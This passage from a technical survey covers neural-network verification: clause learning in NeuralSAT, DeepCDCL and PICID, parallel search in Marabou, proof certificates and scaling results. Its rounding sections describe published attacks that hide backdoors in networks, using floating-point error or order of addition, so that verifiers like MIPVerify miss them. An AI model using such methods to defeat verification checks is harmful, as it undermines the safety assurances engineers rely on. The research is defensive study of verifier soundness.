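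The reduction to the relevant phases is essential. If the solver negated the whole path, it would learn "the third ReLU is inactive or the first ReLU is inactive". In the branch where the third ReLU is inactive, this clause is already true and excludes nothing. In the branch where it is active, the clause only forces the first ReLU to be inactive, which is the case the solver was about to examine anyway. The same holds for any search tree, because every other leaf differs from the refuted path in the phase of at least one neuron on that path and so already satisfies the clause.

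A whole-path clause can still help in a different tree, where the solver splits on neurons in another order. So Zhou and colleagues, working in α,β-CROWN, build many shallow trees before the main search and collect clauses from them. They also turn clauses into linear constraints that tighten the relaxation. If the phase variables z1 and z3 are 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one, "not both inactive" becomes z1 + z3 ≥ 1. They shorten these constraints to make them useful within the main tree, using scores that estimate how much each neuron on the path contributed to the refutation.

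### NeuralSAT

Clauses can also combine to rule out phases that no single refutation covered. NeuralSAT, the verifier from *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, adopts this part of SAT solving almost unchanged. The paper gives an example with five neurons and four clauses, which amount to these rules:

1. If neuron 1 is active, so is neuron 2.
2. If neuron 1 is active and neuron 5 is inactive, neuron 3 is active.
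3. If neuron 2 is active, so is neuron 4.
4. Neurons 3 and 4 are not both active.

Suppose the solver made neuron 5 inactive in its third decision and makes neuron 1 active in its sixth. The first three rules force neurons 2, 3 and 4 to be active, which contradicts the fourth rule. The solver works backwards from the contradiction, replacing each forced phase with the phases that forced it. This leaves a new clause, "neuron 1 is inactive or neuron 5 is active".

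NeuralSAT returns directly to the third decision, where neuron 5 became inactive, and the new clause immediately makes neuron 1 inactive. This is called *backjumping*. Ordinary backtracking would undo only the sixth decision, but NeuralSAT also discards the fourth and fifth because they played no part in the contradiction. It may then choose different neurons.

NeuralSAT checks each case with linear programming and with bound propagation of the kind α,β-CROWN uses. If the bounds fix further phases, it passes these to the Boolean search as well. It chooses neurons by filtered smart branching and restarts after, for example, 300 nodes or 50 seconds. A restart discards all decisions but keeps the learned clauses, so the next attempt can try a different order of splits. The paper reports that clause learning and restarts together increased the number of verified problems by 53% on a challenging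 benchmark, and that NeuralSAT significantly outperformed Marabou, which did not learn clauses. The comparison with Marabou is weaker evidence about the effect of clause learning because the two tools also compute bounds differently. NeuralSAT's developers later added parallel search, according to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023).

### DeepCDCL

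Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepCDCL*, kept Marabou as the verifier and added clause learning around it. Z3, a general SMT solver, handles the Boolean part. To find the relevant phases on a refuted path, DeepCDCL uses *elastic filtering*, which solves additional linear programs:

1. Allow the solution to violate the constraint of each split by some amount, and minimise the sum of these amounts.
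2. Enforce the constraint with the largest violation, and solve again.
3. Stop when the program has no solution. The splits enforced so far form the conflict.

This filtering takes so long that waiting for each clause would slow the search. DeepCDCL therefore runs it in separate threads, which analyse only the most recent refuted path and put their clauses into a shared pool. The search threads read the pool before each new step. Liu and colleagues used ten threads for the search and ten for the analysis, and gave Marabou 20 threads.

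On the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of 30 minutes per query, DeepCDCL solved 47 more UNSAT queries and two more SAT queries than Marabou. It was more than 100 times faster on eleven queries. On digit classifiers, with a limit of an hour per query, it solved four more UNSAT queries but six fewer SAT queries. Liu and colleagues explain that a DeepCDCL thread that enters a branch without solutions stays there until it has refuted the branch, while Marabou's threads spread over a wider part of the search space.

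For one robustness query on a network with two layers of 256 ReLUs, Marabou examined 179 subqueries and DeepCDCL examined 17. This shows how much a few short clauses can reduce the search, but it is a single chosen case. The overall speed-ups don't come from learning alone, because DeepCDCL also splits input ranges a limited number of times and uses a leaner version of Marabou's data structures. On ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, the input splits may account for much of the gain.

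### PICID: clauses from proofs

PICID gets its clauses without solving further linear programs to find the conflict. When Marabou refutes a subquery in proof-producing mode, it records which equations and bounds lead to the contradiction, much like the equation for y above. Isac and colleagues trace each of these bounds to its origin:

- If the bound belongs to the original query, PICID ignores it.
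- If it comes from a split, PICID adds the opposite phase to the clause.
- If Marabou derived it from earlier bounds, PICID examines that derivation in the same way.

For the three-ReLU query, this gives the one-phase clause found by hand. Before following the derived bounds, PICID discards any that are unnecessary for the refutation, since each may add more phases. It also stores the clause for each derived bound, so it doesn't repeat the analysis when another refutation uses the same bound. The tracing always ends, because a derivation can refer only to earlier bounds.

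The SAT solver CaDiCaL runs the search, and Marabou chooses which neuron to split on next by combining its own rule with VSIDS, a standard SAT rule that prioritises variables from recent conflicts. CaDiCaL sends Marabou each phase it fixes, and Marabou tightens its bounds and returns any phases that now follow. If CaDiCaL's conflict analysis requires the reason for one of these phases, Marabou produces a clause by the same tracing method. So far, PICID supports only ReLU networks.

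Isac and colleagues compared PICID with proof-producing Marabou on four benchmarks from the annual competition. The SafeNLP text classifiers have 128 neurons, the Cersyve networks have 64 to 198, and the digit classifiers have 512 or 1,024 neurons. Each robustness property of the digit classifiers became nine queries, one per wrong digit. The time limit was 90 minutes for ACAS Xu and the digits and 30 minutes for the other two. The table gives the number of solved queries, SAT first and UNSAT second. The Marabou column shows results for the version that writes proofs in PICID's format.

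| Benchmark | Queries | Marabou | PICID | PICID, 16 cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 180 | 40 + 82 | 42 + 95 | 45 + 110 |
| Cersyve | 20 | 10 + 7 | 10 + 8 | 10 + 10 |
| SafeNLP | 1,080 | 578 + 202 | 620 + 246 | 632 + 263 |
| Digits | 540 | 36 + 165 | 25 + 209 | 54 + 215 |

On the UNSAT queries that all the compared methods solved, PICID was on average 2.3 to 5 times as fast as this baseline with one core, depending on the benchmark, and 4 to 10.2 times as fast with 16 cores. However, its Cersyve results include a wrong UNSAT answer. On SAT queries, the single-core speedup ranged from 2.9 down to 0.66 on the digits, where PICID was slower than the baseline and solved 11 fewer queries. Like DeepCDCL, PICID helps most on UNSAT queries, because the solver has to refute the whole search tree.

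Marabou is faster when it writes proofs in its own format, and PICID's advantage over that version on the same UNSAT queries falls to between 1.6 and 3.9 times. Both Marabou baselines produce proofs, which rules out some of Marabou's other features, so these figures don't compare PICID with Marabou at its fastest. NeuralSAT solved all 180 ACAS Xu queries. Isac and colleagues attribute its lead to fast incomplete methods, which PICID leaves out because their results are harder to prove in detail.

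### Reusing clauses in related queries

Engineers often pose many similar queries about one network, for example to find the largest pixel change that leaves a label intact. Marabou normally starts each one from nothing. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, keep the conflicts from earlier queries and reuse them when a new query is a *refinement* of an old one. This requires three things:

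- Both queries are about the same network.
- Every input that the new query allows was also allowed in the old one.
- Every output that satisfies the new output property also satisfied the old one.

To see why this is valid, suppose the old query had no solution with a certain combination of phases, but the new one does. That solution's input and output are also allowed in the old query, and its neurons are in the same phases because the network is the same. It therefore also solves the old query with that combination, which is a contradiction.

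A solver can safely reuse a learned clause on a stricter query, but not always on a looser one. For the two-ReLU network, query B (y ≥ 0.6) yields the clause "the first ReLU is inactive". The clause remains valid for y ≥ 0.7, where fewer outputs count as violations. It is false for query A (y ≥ 0.4), where every solution has the first ReLU active, so a solver that reused it there would wrongly answer UNSAT.

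The method loads the inherited clauses into CaDiCaL at the start of each query. After bound propagation at each node, it checks whether the phases fixed so far contradict any clause or force further phases. Marabou still controls the search, unlike in PICID. The implementation also doesn't reduce conflicts to the relevant phases, so each clause covers a whole path. Such clauses can still help because the new query has its own search tree, but Elsaleh and colleagues note that shorter ones could be more effective.

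They measured the gains on three tasks. The first was to find the robustness radius of each of 1,000 digits to within 0.001 by binary search. The search moves between larger and smaller radii, so each query reuses conflicts only from earlier queries with a larger radius. Reuse cut the average time from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a speed-up of 1.35 times, and raised the number of completed searches from 160 to 185. The average search recorded 107 conflicts, which pruned a subquery or fixed a phase only about eight times.

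The queries in the second task came from training a network that certifies a spacecraft docking controller. Whenever a query exceeded its time limit, the solver split the widest input range in half, and both new queries inherited the original query's conflicts. Inheriting conflicts cut the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a speed-up of 1.92 times. This average covers only the 491 queries that needed input splits, not the 189 that didn't, so the gain over the whole training run was smaller. Inherited conflicts had an effect only 1.7 times per task on average, but one refutation near the root can remove a large part of the search tree.

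The third task was to find a small set of pixels that determines the label of a traffic sign. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced reusable conflicts. For those images, reusing the conflicts made the final sets only about 0.5% smaller on average (844 pixels instead of 849), but the solver reached small sets sooner.

The four approaches to learning differ mainly in how they arrive at a clause:

| System | What runs the Boolean search | What checks each case | How it shortens a conflict |
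|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | its own SAT-style search | linear programs and bound propagation | combines existing clauses |
| DeepCDCL | Z3 | Marabou | further linear programs, in separate threads |
| PICID | CaDiCaL | Marabou | traces the bounds in the proof |
| Incremental Marabou | Marabou, with CaDiCaL checking inherited clauses | Marabou | does not shorten it |

### Parallel search

The branches of a search tree are independent, so different processors can work on them at the same time. The difficulty is that nobody knows in advance which branches will be hard. Marabou's *split-and-conquer* mode finds out as it goes:

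1. Divide the query into as many subqueries as there are processors, and put them in a queue.
2. Each free processor takes a subquery and works on it for a limited time.
3. If it finds a solution, the whole query is SAT. If it refutes the subquery, it takes the next one.
4. If the time runs out, it divides the subquery into four, gives each part 1.5 times the old limit and returns them to the queue.
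5. If the queue is empty and no processor is still working, the query is UNSAT.

The 2020 experiments used settings of four and 1.5, with an initial time limit of 0.1 seconds per neuron, or 30 seconds for an ACAS Xu network.

On an UNSAT query, fewer than a quarter of all attempts can time out, because each timeout produces four new subqueries. Timed-out attempts may take up a larger share of the computing time, since each runs to its full limit.

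Wu and colleagues tested the method on ACAS Xu, on networks for taxiing aircraft, and on digit classifiers. The parallel versions ran on eight cores, and each query had a one-hour time limit. The table also includes Neurify, a verifier that combines symbolic bounds with linear programming.

| Method | ACAS Xu (180) | Taxiing (200) | Digits (300) | All (680) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou, one processor | 141 | 175 | 151 | 467 |
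| Split-and-conquer, input ranges | 175 | 144 | 97 | 416 |
| Split-and-conquer, phases | 170 | 181 | 203 | 554 |
| Split-and-conquer, best combination | 176 | 184 | 214 | 574 |
| Neurify | 172 | 181 | 180 | 533 |

On the image networks, which have 128 to 2,048 inputs, splitting input ranges across eight cores solved fewer queries than using one processor without splitting them. On ACAS Xu, input splits were slightly better than phase splits. These results support Marabou's practice of choosing the type of split by the number of inputs.

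The best combination makes that choice, uses polarity to decide which phase to try first, and adds *iterative propagation*. Before the search, this step temporarily puts each undecided ReLU into its easier phase and tries for two seconds to refute the query. If it succeeds, the other phase must hold, which amounts to learning a clause that contains only that phase. Longer attempts fix the phases of more neurons, but in a separate test, going beyond eight seconds per ReLU did not justify the extra preprocessing. Neurify was much faster than Marabou on most of the queries Neurify solved, but it solved few more after the first 25 minutes.

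The method also works on far more processors. Wu and colleagues ran it on five of the hardest UNSAT queries about ACAS Xu, using up to 1,000 cloud workers. The running time fell steadily up to more than a hundred workers and levelled off only when it was down to a few minutes.

Workers in split-and-conquer mode do not share what they learn. PICID uses the same scheme, with a separate copy of CaDiCaL for each subquery, so two workers may derive the same clause independently. Isac and colleagues plan to let workers share clauses and their proofs.

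In Marabou's *portfolio mode*, each processor works on the whole query with a different random seed. This suits SAT queries, because the search ends as soon as one run finds a solution. On an UNSAT query, each processor has to refute the entire tree by itself, so the speedup is limited to how much faster the fastest run is than a typical one.

Most of these splitting methods are available in Marabou. The 2026 *Marabou Tutorial* lists `--snc` for split-and-conquer, `--num-workers` for the number of processors and `--branch` for the splitting rule, with `relu-violation`, `polarity` and `babsr` among the choices. The option for proofs, `--prove-unsat`, does not work with `--snc`, a restriction that PICID removes. Wu and colleagues were still adding clause learning to the solver when they described Marabou 2.0 in early 2024, and Isac and colleagues have published PICID's code in a separate archive.

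## How far an answer can be trusted

An UNSAT answer can mislead an engineer in three ways. The solver may have made a mistake and missed a violating input. The answer may be correct for the network as a mathematical function, while the program that runs on the aircraft or the phone computes something slightly different. Or the property may not express what the engineer meant, as happened with some of the ACAS Xu properties. Rounding often causes the first two problems.

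### Rounding in the simplex tableau

Computers usually store real numbers in floating-point form, which keeps about 16 significant decimal digits in double precision and 7 in single precision, and they round after every operation. In double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3 gives about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ instead of 0.

Rounding errors do little harm in most calculations, but simplex can magnify them. Each pivot divides an equation by one of its coefficients and adds multiples of the result to the other equations, so errors can build up over a long run. If a coefficient should be 0 but the computer stores 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷, a pivot on it multiplies the whole equation by about 1.8 × 10¹⁶. Rounding can also produce a false UNSAT. Simplex reports a failure when no variable in an equation can move in the required direction, which it determines from the signs of the coefficients. If rounding turns a small positive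 coefficient into zero, the solver may rule out the only variable that could have moved in that direction.

Exact fractions would avoid all this, and most SMT solvers use them, but Katz and colleagues put the cost at a slowdown of at least ten times. Reluplex therefore uses floating-point numbers with some safeguards:

- It tries to avoid pivots that divide by extremely small numbers.
- After a certain number of pivots, it measures the accumulated error. It takes the current values of the non-basic variables, recalculates the basic ones from the original equations and adds up the differences.
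- If the total exceeds a threshold, it rebuilds the tableau from the original equations. This usually takes far fewer pivots than the search did, so less error builds up.

Katz and colleagues say that these measures increase confidence in the results but do not guarantee soundness. The rebuilding itself uses rounded arithmetic, and a wrong failure can occur between two checks. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) reports that, on large benchmarks, other researchers had already seen occasional wrong results from both Reluplex and MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier by Tjeng and colleagues.

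### Verifiers caught giving wrong answers

Jia and Rinard then searched for wrong answers systematically. They looked for images that MIPVerify declares robust by the narrowest possible margin:

1. Darken an image until MIPVerify is about to change its verdict. At the chosen brightness it still reports that the network is robust, but lowering the brightness factor by less than 10⁻⁷ changes the answer.
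2. Use MIPVerify to find the permitted alteration that comes closest to changing the label. The correct class now leads by almost nothing.
3. Add random changes of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ to patches of pixels and keep those that reduce the lead, until rounding in the network's own computation changes the label.

They applied this to 32 handwritten digits and 32 colour photographs, with five ways of computing convolutions in PyTorch. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a misclassified image inside the range that MIPVerify had declared safe. Of these 82 cases, 66 involved photographs and 32 involved Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors.

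The search picked images at the very edge of robustness, so these figures don't estimate how often a verifier is wrong about an ordinary image. CROWN, which relies on bound propagation alone, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digits but for none of the darkened ones. Its bounds are loose, so a successful proof usually leaves some room for rounding error.

That room disappears if an attacker can design the network. Jia and Rinard built a network with two outputs, a constant 10⁻⁷ and a ReLU that is never active in exact arithmetic. CROWN proved that the constant output is always higher. In practice, rounding pushed the ReLU above 10⁻⁷ for some inputs, and the label changed in all five implementations. An attacker could also multiply both scores by 10⁷ to make them look ordinary.

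Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a complete neural network verifier*, attacked the solver instead. They built a network that causes numerical errors in MIPVerify's mixed-integer solver and used it to hide a *backdoor*, meaning harmful behaviour that a secret trigger switches on. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, repeated the attack on several verifiers. It misled MIPVerify and two others that use optimisation, but the verifiers based on bound propagation detected the backdoor. Zombori and colleagues found that adding a very small perturbation to the weights before verification stops this attack, but they expected that others would be possible.

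Jia and Rinard argue that no fixed safety margin guarantees a correct result, because a designer can make a network amplify rounding errors by any amount. For instance, proving robustness to changes of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999 would not be enough. They prefer verifiers that round every bound outwards, so that the computed range always contains the true one. Exact mixed-integer solvers also exist, but they are probably too slow, and their results would hold only for a network that also runs in exact arithmetic.

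Neither Jia and Rinard nor Szász and colleagues tested Marabou, but it also runs simplex in floating-point arithmetic. Rounding is unlikely to cause a wrong answer when the engineers trained the network themselves and the property holds by a wide margin. An UNSAT answer without further evidence deserves much less trust if the network comes from an untrusted source.

### The network that actually runs

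A verifier that makes no mistakes can still miss what the deployed program does. Floating-point addition depends on the order of the terms. Let ω = 2⁵³, the point from which double precision can no longer represent odd numbers:

- (ω + 1) − ω = 0, because ω + 1 rounds back to ω.
- (ω − ω) + 1 = 1, with no rounding at all.

In real arithmetic both sums are 1. If a verifier adds the terms in the second order with outward rounding, no step needs rounding, so it reports a range containing only 1. This is correct for the mathematical network, but a program that adds in the first order gets 0. Szász and colleagues prove more generally that a range computed with outward rounding always contains the exact value, but contains the deployed program's result only if the verifier adds in a suitable order. They suspect that finding such an order is NP-hard in general.

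They turned sums like these into detector neurons that activate a backdoor. One of their digit classifiers labels 98.11% of test images correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. Another is sensitive to the order of addition. On the same graphics processor with the same software, it labels 0.11% correctly when given images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

All eight verifiers tested missed the precision backdoor and the hardest of the three order-based backdoors. That order-based backdoor never activated in any of the eight environments tested, so it shows a gap in the guarantee more than a practical danger. Ordinary training also doesn't produce weights like 2⁵³. The experiments mainly concern sabotage, but they also show that the same network can compute different functions depending on how it is executed.

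Verifying the deployed function requires knowing the order of its operations, which Cordeiro and colleagues explain is hard to determine. ONNX files don't record the order. Parallel hardware can change it from run to run, and software libraries may choose a different convolution algorithm depending on the workload or merge neighbouring layers to save time. In principle, software verifiers could analyse the low-level code instead, but they work poorly on programs of this size.

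Integer arithmetic removes much of the difficulty because adding integers involves no rounding, as long as the total fits, so the order doesn't matter. For other networks, Jia and Rinard suggest a related method that rounds each result to the nearest multiple of s₀·s₁, where all activations are multiples of s₀ and all weights are multiples of s₁. This removes the error completely if s₀·s₁ is more than twice the largest possible error. For floating-point networks, Szász and colleagues expect that a sound verifier will have to assume a deterministic environment and copy its precision, rounding and order of addition exactly. VNN-LIB 2.0 lets users request a floating-point analysis, but Marabou's proofs concern the network in real arithmetic.

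### Counterexamples on the edge

Running the network on the reported input is normally enough to check a SAT answer, but rounding can make the result uncertain when the output is very close to the limit. The annual competition used to accept counterexamples that slightly violated the constraints. Ladner and colleagues explain that this was unsatisfactory because loosening the constraints changes the property being checked. One tool could prove the original property while another found a counterexample to the loosened one, and both answers could count as correct.

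In 2026 the organisers changed the rule. The input must now satisfy the specification exactly. They run it through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks, and look at the output:

| Output in the reference run | Points for the SAT answer | Refutes another tool's UNSAT? |
|---|---|---|
| satisfies the constraints exactly | full | yes |
| misses them by at most 0.0001 | full | no |
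| misses them by more | counts as incorrect | no |

The example network's highest output is 0.5, so a query with the output property y ≥ 0.50005 is UNSAT. A tool that returns SAT with x = 0.5 still gets full points because the output misses the limit by only 0.00005. A tool that returns UNSAT also keeps its points. But if the input property is x ≤ 1, x = 1.00001 fails whatever the output is.

The difference matters because a correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. The reference run also uses rounded arithmetic, so a borderline counterexample might pass in one version of the software and fail in another. The rule also leaves most UNSAT answers unexamined, so a wrong one goes unnoticed unless another tool finds an exact counterexample.

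### A certificate for query B

The user needs a proof to check an UNSAT answer directly. Some queries probably have no short proof, because proving safety is coNP-complete. But a short proof always exists for a single leaf of the search tree, where Marabou has derived a contradiction from linear constraints alone.

A proof that the linear constraints have no solution takes the form of a weighted sum of the equations. Every solution satisfies each equation in the query, so it also satisfies any weighted sum of them. The bounds on the variables limit how large the left-hand side of the sum can be. If that limit is below the right-hand side, the constraints have no solution. Farkas' lemma, a classical theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable weights exist whenever the constraints contradict each other. The list of weights is called a *Farkas certificate*.

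Splitting query B on the first ReLU leaves y ≤ 0.5 in the active case and y ≤ 0 in the inactive case, both below the required 0.6. In the active case, where y = x − 2·f2, the bound comes from adding f2 ≥ 0 and f2 ≥ x − 0.5. In terms of Marabou's equations, where a1 = f1 − b1 and a2 = f2 − b2, the certificates are:

| Equation | Weight, first ReLU active | Weight, first ReLU inactive |
|---|---|---|
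| x − b1 = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x − b2 = 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| f1 − 2·f2 − y = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| f1 − b1 − a1 = 0 | −1 | 0 |
| f2 − b2 − a2 = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | a1 − a2 − f2 − y = −0.5 | f1 − 2·f2 − y = 0 |
| Largest possible left-hand side | −0.6 | −0.6 |

In the active case, a1 is at most 0, a2 and f2 are at least 0, and y is at least 0.6. The left-hand side is therefore at most −0.6 and cannot equal −0.5. In the inactive case, f1 is at most 0, so the left-hand side is again at most −0.6 and cannot equal 0.

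In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) showed how to extract these weights from simplex and added the method to Marabou. Pivoting only combines equations, so every row of the tableau is a weighted sum of the original ones. When simplex fails, the row that caused the failure contains the contradiction, and the weights that produced that row are the certificate.

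A certificate can still be valid if its weights are slightly off. Suppose rounding changes the first weight in the active case from 1 to 1.001. The terms in x and b1 then leave a remainder of 0.001·x − 0.001·b1. Since x and b1 both lie between −1 and 1, this adds at most 0.002, so the left-hand side is at most −0.598, which is still below −0.5. The checker works from the original equations, so accumulated error in the solver's tableau doesn't matter as long as the weights still give a contradiction.

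### Proof trees and lemmas

A proof for the whole query is a tree with the same shape as the search tree. Every inner node records a case split, and every leaf contains a Farkas certificate. The proof for query B has one split and two leaves.

Marabou also derives bounds from the ReLUs during the search, and no weighted sum of equations can justify those. The proof records each one as a *lemma*, which consists of a bound that follows from the equations, a certificate for that bound, and a second bound that follows from the first by a rule about ReLUs. For example, if f ≤ 5 follows from the equations for a ReLU's output f, then its input b is also at most 5.

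Query B needs no split if the proof uses a lemma. The lemma can record the first step of the backward propagation described earlier, where f1 ≥ 0.6 implies that the first ReLU is active and therefore that a1 ≤ 0. With this bound, the certificate for the active case refutes the entire query, and the proof tree is a single node.

The checker starts at the root and does the following at each node:

1. If the node is a leaf, compute the weighted sum and confirm the contradiction.
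2. Otherwise, confirm that the split covers both phases of a ReLU that occurs in the query.
3. Check each lemma's certificate and its ReLU rule, and tighten the bounds accordingly.
4. Repeat for both branches.

The checker never has to pivot, choose a neuron to split on or run a search, which makes it much simpler than Marabou.

Isac and colleagues tested the method on 180 ACAS Xu queries. Marabou produced certificates for 113 of them (some of the others are satisfiable and don't need one). The checker that comes with Marabou certified over 99.99% of the 1.46 million leaves in the proof trees. Producing the proofs slowed verification by 5.7% on average, and checking them was usually considerably faster than solving the query.

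The percentage is less reassuring than it looks, because a single uncertified leaf could contain an input that violates the property. In later experiments on ACAS Xu, one query either failed certification or ran out of memory. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues suspect in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) that Marabou is numerically unstable on that query. Producing proofs at least made the failure visible, since without them the result would have looked like any other UNSAT.

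The 5.7% also excludes the slowdown from switching off some of Marabou's faster techniques. Users have to do this because those techniques don't yet produce proofs. They include bounds from DeepPoly-style linear relaxations, which Marabou uses by default.

### A checker with its own proof

Marabou's own checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, as Cordeiro and colleagues point out, so a rounding error or a bug could make it accept a false certificate. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) presents a second checker, written in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover. It computes with exact numbers of any length. Imandra can prove theorems about programs written in it, so the proofs are about the same code that runs.

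Imandra has verified two statements about the core of the checker. The first is the direction of Farkas' lemma that the checker needs, that constraints have no solution if some combination of them is contradictory. The second is that the linear part of the query then has no solution. To make these proofs easier, Desmartin and colleagues restated the lemma in terms of polynomials, as earlier work in other theorem provers had done. They showed by hand how to convert Marabou's certificates to the new form.

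The guarantee doesn't yet cover the entire checker. The checker's soundness also depends on whether the splits cover all cases and whether the ReLU rules behind the lemmas are right. Desmartin and colleagues proved several results of this kind in Imandra and see them as steps towards certifying the whole checker. The checker supports only ReLU networks.

The exact checker is slower than the C++ version, partly because the fractions in a long calculation can grow to hundreds of digits. Desmartin and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between reliability and scalability. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), which presents an earlier version, adds that Imandra's reasoning environment is not optimised for running programs quickly. A user could check most proofs with the C++ program and use the exact one for the cases that matter most.

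Even a perfect checker would miss errors in how Marabou reads its input, because the checker receives the list of equations, bounds and ReLUs that Marabou worked on, not the ONNX file or the property as the user wrote it. If Marabou misreads the file, the proof will be valid for a different network from the one the user supplied.

### Proof minimisation

Proofs can be very large. An ACAS Xu query has roughly 600 equations, so a certificate may contain up to 600 weights. In the 2025 experiments, the average ACAS Xu proof had about 302,000 certificates, or up to 180 million weights. With a 16 GB limit, 57 of the 180 queries ran out of memory.

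Much of this is unnecessary, because Marabou stores every lemma as soon as it derives it, before it is clear whether the proof will need it. Isac and colleagues remove the excess in two steps. The first traces which lemmas a certificate uses, much as PICID traces bounds to learn its clauses. The maximum of a weighted sum depends only on the upper bounds of variables with positive coefficients and the lower bounds of those with negative coefficients, so the proof keeps only the lemmas that established these bounds and any lemmas those depend on.

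The second step uses the slack in each contradiction to remove unneeded lemmas. In the active case of query B, suppose Marabou has also derived the lemma f2 ≥ 0.1. The left-hand side is then at most −0.7, which is 0.2 below the required −0.5. Without the lemma, f2 ≥ 0 still holds and the left-hand side is at most −0.6, which is still a contradiction, so the lemma can be removed. The algorithm removes the lemmas with the smallest effect first, as long as some slack remains. Isac and colleagues prove that this leaves the smallest possible set of lemmas for that certificate.

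This doesn't guarantee the smallest proof overall, because dropping one lemma may also make many earlier ones unnecessary. A variant therefore tries to remove the lemmas with the most dependencies first. The table shows its results, averaged over the queries that all versions solved. MaxLeaky is a small wine classifier with several types of activation function, and CORA here means a set of queries about a digit classifier.

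| Benchmark | Certificates per proof | Checking time | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 → 53,145 | 66.4 → 8.2 s | 266 → 288 s |
| Cersyve | 163,592 → 51,493 | 13.8 → 2.8 s | 87 → 105 s |
| CORA | 49,202 → 11,550 | 1,633 → 365 s | 1,278 → 1,406 s |
| MaxLeaky | 55,343 → 34,847 | 2.7 → 1.9 s | 61 → 60 s |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 → 8,027 | 0.32 → 0.11 s | 0.55 → 0.59 s |
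| SafeNLP | 55,067 → 10,063 | 5.9 → 1.0 s | 14.7 → 15.9 s |

Minimisation shrank proofs by 37% to 82% and cut checking times by 29% to 88%, but verification took up to 20% longer. In the CORA row, checking the proofs before minimisation took longer than finding them, which qualifies the 2022 finding that checking takes little time.

Most of the reduction comes from tracing alone. On ACAS Xu, tracing without the second step raised the number of proved UNSAT queries from 82 to 107, and no query ran out of memory. The more elaborate variant in the table proved only 96, and 20 queries ran out of memory. It gives slightly smaller proofs on average but is not always the better choice.

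### Proofs about a smaller network

Another way to get a shorter proof is to prove the property for a simpler network. Elboher and colleagues proposed this in June 2025, using the tool CORA to produce the merged networks with interval biases described earlier. In the example network, f2 lies between 0 and 0.5, so −2·f2 lies between −1 and 0. If we replace the second neuron with an unknown p, where −1 ≤ p ≤ 0, we get the smaller network y = f1 + p. Every output of the original network is also a possible output of the smaller one.

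The full proof then has two independent parts. The first is a Marabou proof tree, as before, showing that the query about the smaller network is UNSAT. The second shows that the smaller network covers all the behaviour of the original. To verify the second part, the checker doesn't need to work out which neurons to merge; it goes through the layers one at a time and confirms that each interval equals the removed weights multiplied by the bounds of the removed neurons, here −2 times the range from 0 to 0.5.

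The smaller network is enough for the output property y ≥ 1.1, because f1 + p never exceeds 1. It is too coarse for query B, because it allows y = 1 at x = 1, where the real output is 0. The method then restores some merged neurons and tries again. To save time, it runs the verifier without producing proofs until it gets an UNSAT answer, then generates both parts of the proof.

Elboher and colleagues describe this as work in progress and report no measurements. They expect smaller networks to give smaller proofs, but the reduction will depend on how many neurons the method can merge before the smaller network becomes too coarse to prove anything.

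## How large a network can be verified

Parameter count alone is a poor guide to whether a network can be verified. In the 2026 verification competition, one tool proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only two of thirteen tools solved more than nine of the 80 queries about a network that the organisers list as having 275 parameters. A network's size largely determines how long each step of the search takes, but the number of steps depends much more on the query and the network's training.

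### Reluplex in 2017

The ACAS Xu networks, with 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 parameters each, were at the limit of what could be verified in 2017. Reluplex solved each of eight simple queries in 2 to 93 seconds. Gurobi and the general SMT solvers mostly failed on these queries, and their few successes took from a second to 2.7 hours. Katz and colleagues attribute the SMT solvers' poor results to their exact arithmetic and lack of direct support for ReLUs.

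The actual safety properties took far longer:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time | Case splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | UNSAT | 394,517 s (4.6 days) | 1,522,384 |
| 1 | 4 | timeout | – | – |
| 3 | 42 | UNSAT | 28,156 s (7.8 hours) | 52,080 |
| 4 | 42 | UNSAT | 12,475 s (3.5 hours) | 23,940 |
| 6 | 1 | UNSAT | 180,288 s (50 hours) | 548,496 |
| 7 | 1 | timeout | – | – |
| 8 | 1 | SAT | 40,102 s (11 hours) | 116,697 |

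All these networks have the same architecture, yet property 1 took an average of 2.7 hours per network and property 4 took five minutes. Property 1 covers a distant, slow intruder in any direction and with any heading, while properties 3 and 4 confine the intruder to a narrow region straight ahead. Katz and colleagues likewise attribute the timeout on property 7 to its large input domain and the particular network.

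Checking property 1 took an average of about 37,000 splits per network, far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of phases. The search was also shallow. For property 8, the deepest chain of nested splits had 69 levels out of a possible 300, one for each ReLU.

The robustness experiments isolate the effect of the input region, since the network and the central input stay the same while the radius grows. The table gives the results for three of the five inputs, with times in seconds:

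| Radius | Input 1 | Input 3 | Input 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | UNSAT, 57 | UNSAT, 1 | UNSAT, 6 |
| 0.025 | UNSAT, 609 | UNSAT, 53 | UNSAT, 221 |
| 0.05 | SAT, 24 | UNSAT, 99 | UNSAT, 1,331 |
| 0.075 | SAT, 239 | UNSAT, 436 | UNSAT, 4,344 |
| 0.1 | SAT, 135 | UNSAT, 863 | UNSAT, 14,560 |

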